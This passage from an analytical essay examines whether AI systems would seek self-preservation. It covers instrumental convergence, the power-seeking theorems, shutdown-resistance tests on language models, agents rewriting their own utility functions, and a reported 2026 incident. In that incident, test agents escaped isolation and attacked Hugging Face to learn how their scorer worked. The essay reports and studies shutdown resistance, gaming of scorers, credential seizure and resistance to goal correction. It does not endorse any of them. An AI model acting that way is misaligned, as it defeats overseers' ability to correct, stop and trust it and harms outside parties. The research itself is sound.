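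The proof covers only optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. A designer who gave the highest reward to being off would have picked one of the 6 exceptions on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

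Trained behaviour can also differ from optimal behaviour. Turner himself later argued that reward usually shapes a system without becoming its goal. If so, a system trained on a reward might not avoid shutdown even when doing so would earn the most reward. The theorem is a good argument against the view that only an evolved creature could have a reason to stay alive, but it is weak evidence about whether any particular AI system will resist being switched off.

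### Telling a means from an end

An agent drops a means when it no longer serves the agent's goal. Once the coffee is on the table, Russell's robot has no reason to stay on, unless its goal also covers tomorrow's coffee. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to stay on.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases self-preservation on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. To test whether survival is only a means for a chess robot, we could build a better robot and convince the old one that its successor will win more games if it can use the old one's parts. If the old robot's goal is for games to be won, whoever wins them, it should let us dismantle it. If it resists, survival may be one of its fundamental goals. But its goal may instead be to win the games itself, in which case survival is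 still only a means.

The experiment is harder to arrange for an agent whose goal never ends, because staying on nearly always helps it pursue that goal. MacDermott and colleagues' result about pseudo-terminal goals implies that an observer who only watched such an agent could easily mistake survival for its final goal.

A means can also become an end, as collecting keys may have done for Langosco's agents. If staying on was always useful in training, a learned system might come to seek it for its own sake. Survival would then be a fundamental goal of the system on the weakest reading, without any history of natural selection. The key-collecting agents make this more plausible, but they don't show that it has happened with survival.

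### Whether the argument assumes too much about motivation

Boudry thinks natural selection is a better-established source of selfishness than instrumental convergence. As he describes it, the convergence argument holds that a system that is intelligent enough will automatically acquire a drive for self-preservation. He objects in his *Quillette* essay that this argument "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled".

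A defender can reply that the argument needs a system that has a goal, can foresee that being switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal, and chooses its actions accordingly. Intelligence doesn't have to produce a drive. Turner and colleagues' robot avoids the off state with no motive besides reward, and intelligence only helps it work out what to do.

But this reply still depends on assumptions about motivation. A thermostat has the as-if goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, and unplugging it stops it from achieving that goal, but it does nothing to stop us because it can't detect the threat. An ordinary chess program looks ahead only at moves on the board. Omohundro excludes such cases by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, but this definition already includes most of what Boudry doubts.

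Omohundro argues that powerful systems will come to fit his definition. He gives the example of someone whose preferences among three cities form a cycle, and who therefore wastes time and energy travelling from one to the next. A system that can improve itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies, so he concludes that it will end up behaving as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

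Even if he is right, consistency doesn't determine which goals a system has. A flight agent could consistently prefer obeying a request to stop over booking any flight. Its goals could also concern only the next ten minutes, so that a shutdown tonight would make no difference to it. Boudry is therefore right that self-preservation doesn't follow from intelligence alone. But the argument does give a reason to expect it from any capable system that pursues a long-term goal and gives little weight to being told to stop.

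### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Researchers have begun to test whether language models interfere with attempts to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a task and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models managed to keep working. The researchers concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems in some situations, and may be difficult to eliminate.

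*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the tests give some evidence of resistance in current systems, but doubts that they support much stronger conclusions. Most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also questions how much the tests show about situations where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear. It also argues that evidence that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations is not enough to establish that they will do so when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

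The main dispute is about why a model keeps working after it has been told to expect a shutdown. It might have a drive to survive, or it might have misread its instructions. If it has also been told to finish a task, it may conclude that finishing matters more, in which case continuing isn't necessarily disobedience.

Clearer instructions would help separate these explanations. If a model stopped resisting once it learned that the shutdown took priority, that would suggest it had misunderstood. If it still resisted, we could tell it that another model would finish the task equally well. If it then stopped resisting, it was probably protecting the task. A model that resisted even then might value its own survival, or it might just have learned in training to work around interruptions, a habit that need not involve any representation of itself. So resistance to shutdown doesn't establish that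 survival is one of a model's goals, let alone a fundamental one.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more complicated case, because the agents' written reasoning is available. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the report of an outside team that investigated the attack from OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had given its agents a computer security test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

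Some of the tasks in the test were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, others joined in, and the attack grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the automatic scorer worked, and METR concluded that learning this seemed to matter more to them than stealing the answers.

METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in acquiring infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could fall into several groups. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail and warns that they may contain errors. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what produced its behaviour.

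With those caveats, the findings fit instrumental convergence better than a Darwinian drive. Many agents sought access and resources, as Omohundro would predict, but apparently to pass a test. METR doesn't list survival among their reasons. The agents also thought the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. If they had known this, they would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

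Some agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. One thought it had already spoiled its chance of passing, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned an experiment because it might have ruined the agent's own result. We would expect this behavior if agents valued staying in operation as a means to passing. The test is imperfect because every agent expected its run to end once it submitted an answer, so none was choosing between stopping and continuing indefinitely.

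The sacrifices also show that these agents cared about more than their own passes, because an agent that ended its run early gained nothing from what the others learned. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". The agents may have wanted as many agents as possible to pass, or helping may have been a separate goal. METR's evidence doesn't settle which, so we can learn more from it about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about what their fundamental goals were.

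### Rewriting the score

If a designed system pursues its goal by whatever means work, the easiest means might be to change the goal. Menezes thinks that any sufficiently intelligent designed system will eventually do this. His sliding-tile program gets 98 points for solving the puzzle in two steps. If it could also rewrite its utility function so that every arrangement of the tiles scores infinity, Menezes concludes, rewriting would always be the best move because no other score is higher. The program would then have nothing left to achieve and would become inert without solving the puzzle.

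Menezes doesn't think designers can prevent this, because a superhuman intelligence would find a way round any protection they devised. He adds that protection could make matters worse, because the longer the system takes to reach its utility function, the more likely it is to start an evolutionary process first. He expects whatever evolves to put its own persistence above everything else.

The argument fails because the 98 and the infinity come from different utility functions. The program makes its decision with the original function, which gives −*n* to an unsolved grid after *n* steps. If rewriting takes one step, the result scores −1 under that function. Solving the puzzle scores 98, so the program should solve it. It has no reason to rewrite the function afterwards either, since a third step would reduce its score to 97.

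People reason in the same way. A novelist who wants to finish her book wouldn't take a pill that made her content with a blank page, even if she knew she would be happy afterwards, because she now wants a finished book.

Omohundro uses this reasoning to argue that AI systems will normally try to keep their goals. An agent that loves books has a strong reason to avoid becoming one that burns them, because its future self would then work against what it now wants. But keeping a goal is a means of achieving it, so an agent should change its goal when doing so would better serve the original one. Omohundro describes three such cases. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, for example by requiring that the function have the value zero. The function might take up so much storage that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. Or an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real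 desire for revenge and letting them see it.

### Which agents would rewrite their goals

Menezes could reply that some systems might not judge the future by their present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares how three kinds of agent behave when they can change their own utility functions. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but ignores how a change would affect its later behaviour. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, and correctly predicts that a change would make it act differently.

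Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. To put numbers on this, suppose that it normally earns 0.5 per step, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess and moved carelessly. It values each step at 0.9 times the one before. A constant utility of *u* per step is then worth *u*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*u*, and the three agents would make these estimates:

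| Agent | Keep the function | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

So the hedonistic agent rewrites its function, as Menezes expects. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident, because it assumes that it will keep playing just as well. The realistic agent leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds for all realistic agents that start out behaving optimally. Such an agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, but the modified agent will do equally well by the original function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues don't need that restriction.

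Even a hedonistic agent won't necessarily become inactive. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new rewards, and so try to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Survival would then be a means to a goal the agent had given itself, again without any natural selection. In more benign cases, it wouldn't care whether anyone switched it off. They leave open when to expect each outcome.

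The proof about realistic agents covers only changes to the utility function. It doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won. Omohundro describes a similar problem with a robot whose goal is to make its recorded count of victories as high as possible. The robot can increase the count without playing, and doing so wouldn't change its goal. To avoid the problem, its makers would have to give it a goal about winning games rather than about the record of them.

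A realistic agent also has to understand what a modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues assume that it does. An agent with this understanding can cause problems for its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it, because the correction would make things worse according to its current function. If they meant it to learn better goals over time, it may modify itself so that it no longer does.

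These results don't apply directly to the flight agent, because a trained network normally has no explicit utility function. Its developers can also change its goals by training it further, whether or not it would have chosen the change. To protect a goal from this, the agent would have to recognise the threat, care about what happened after the training, and be able to act against it.
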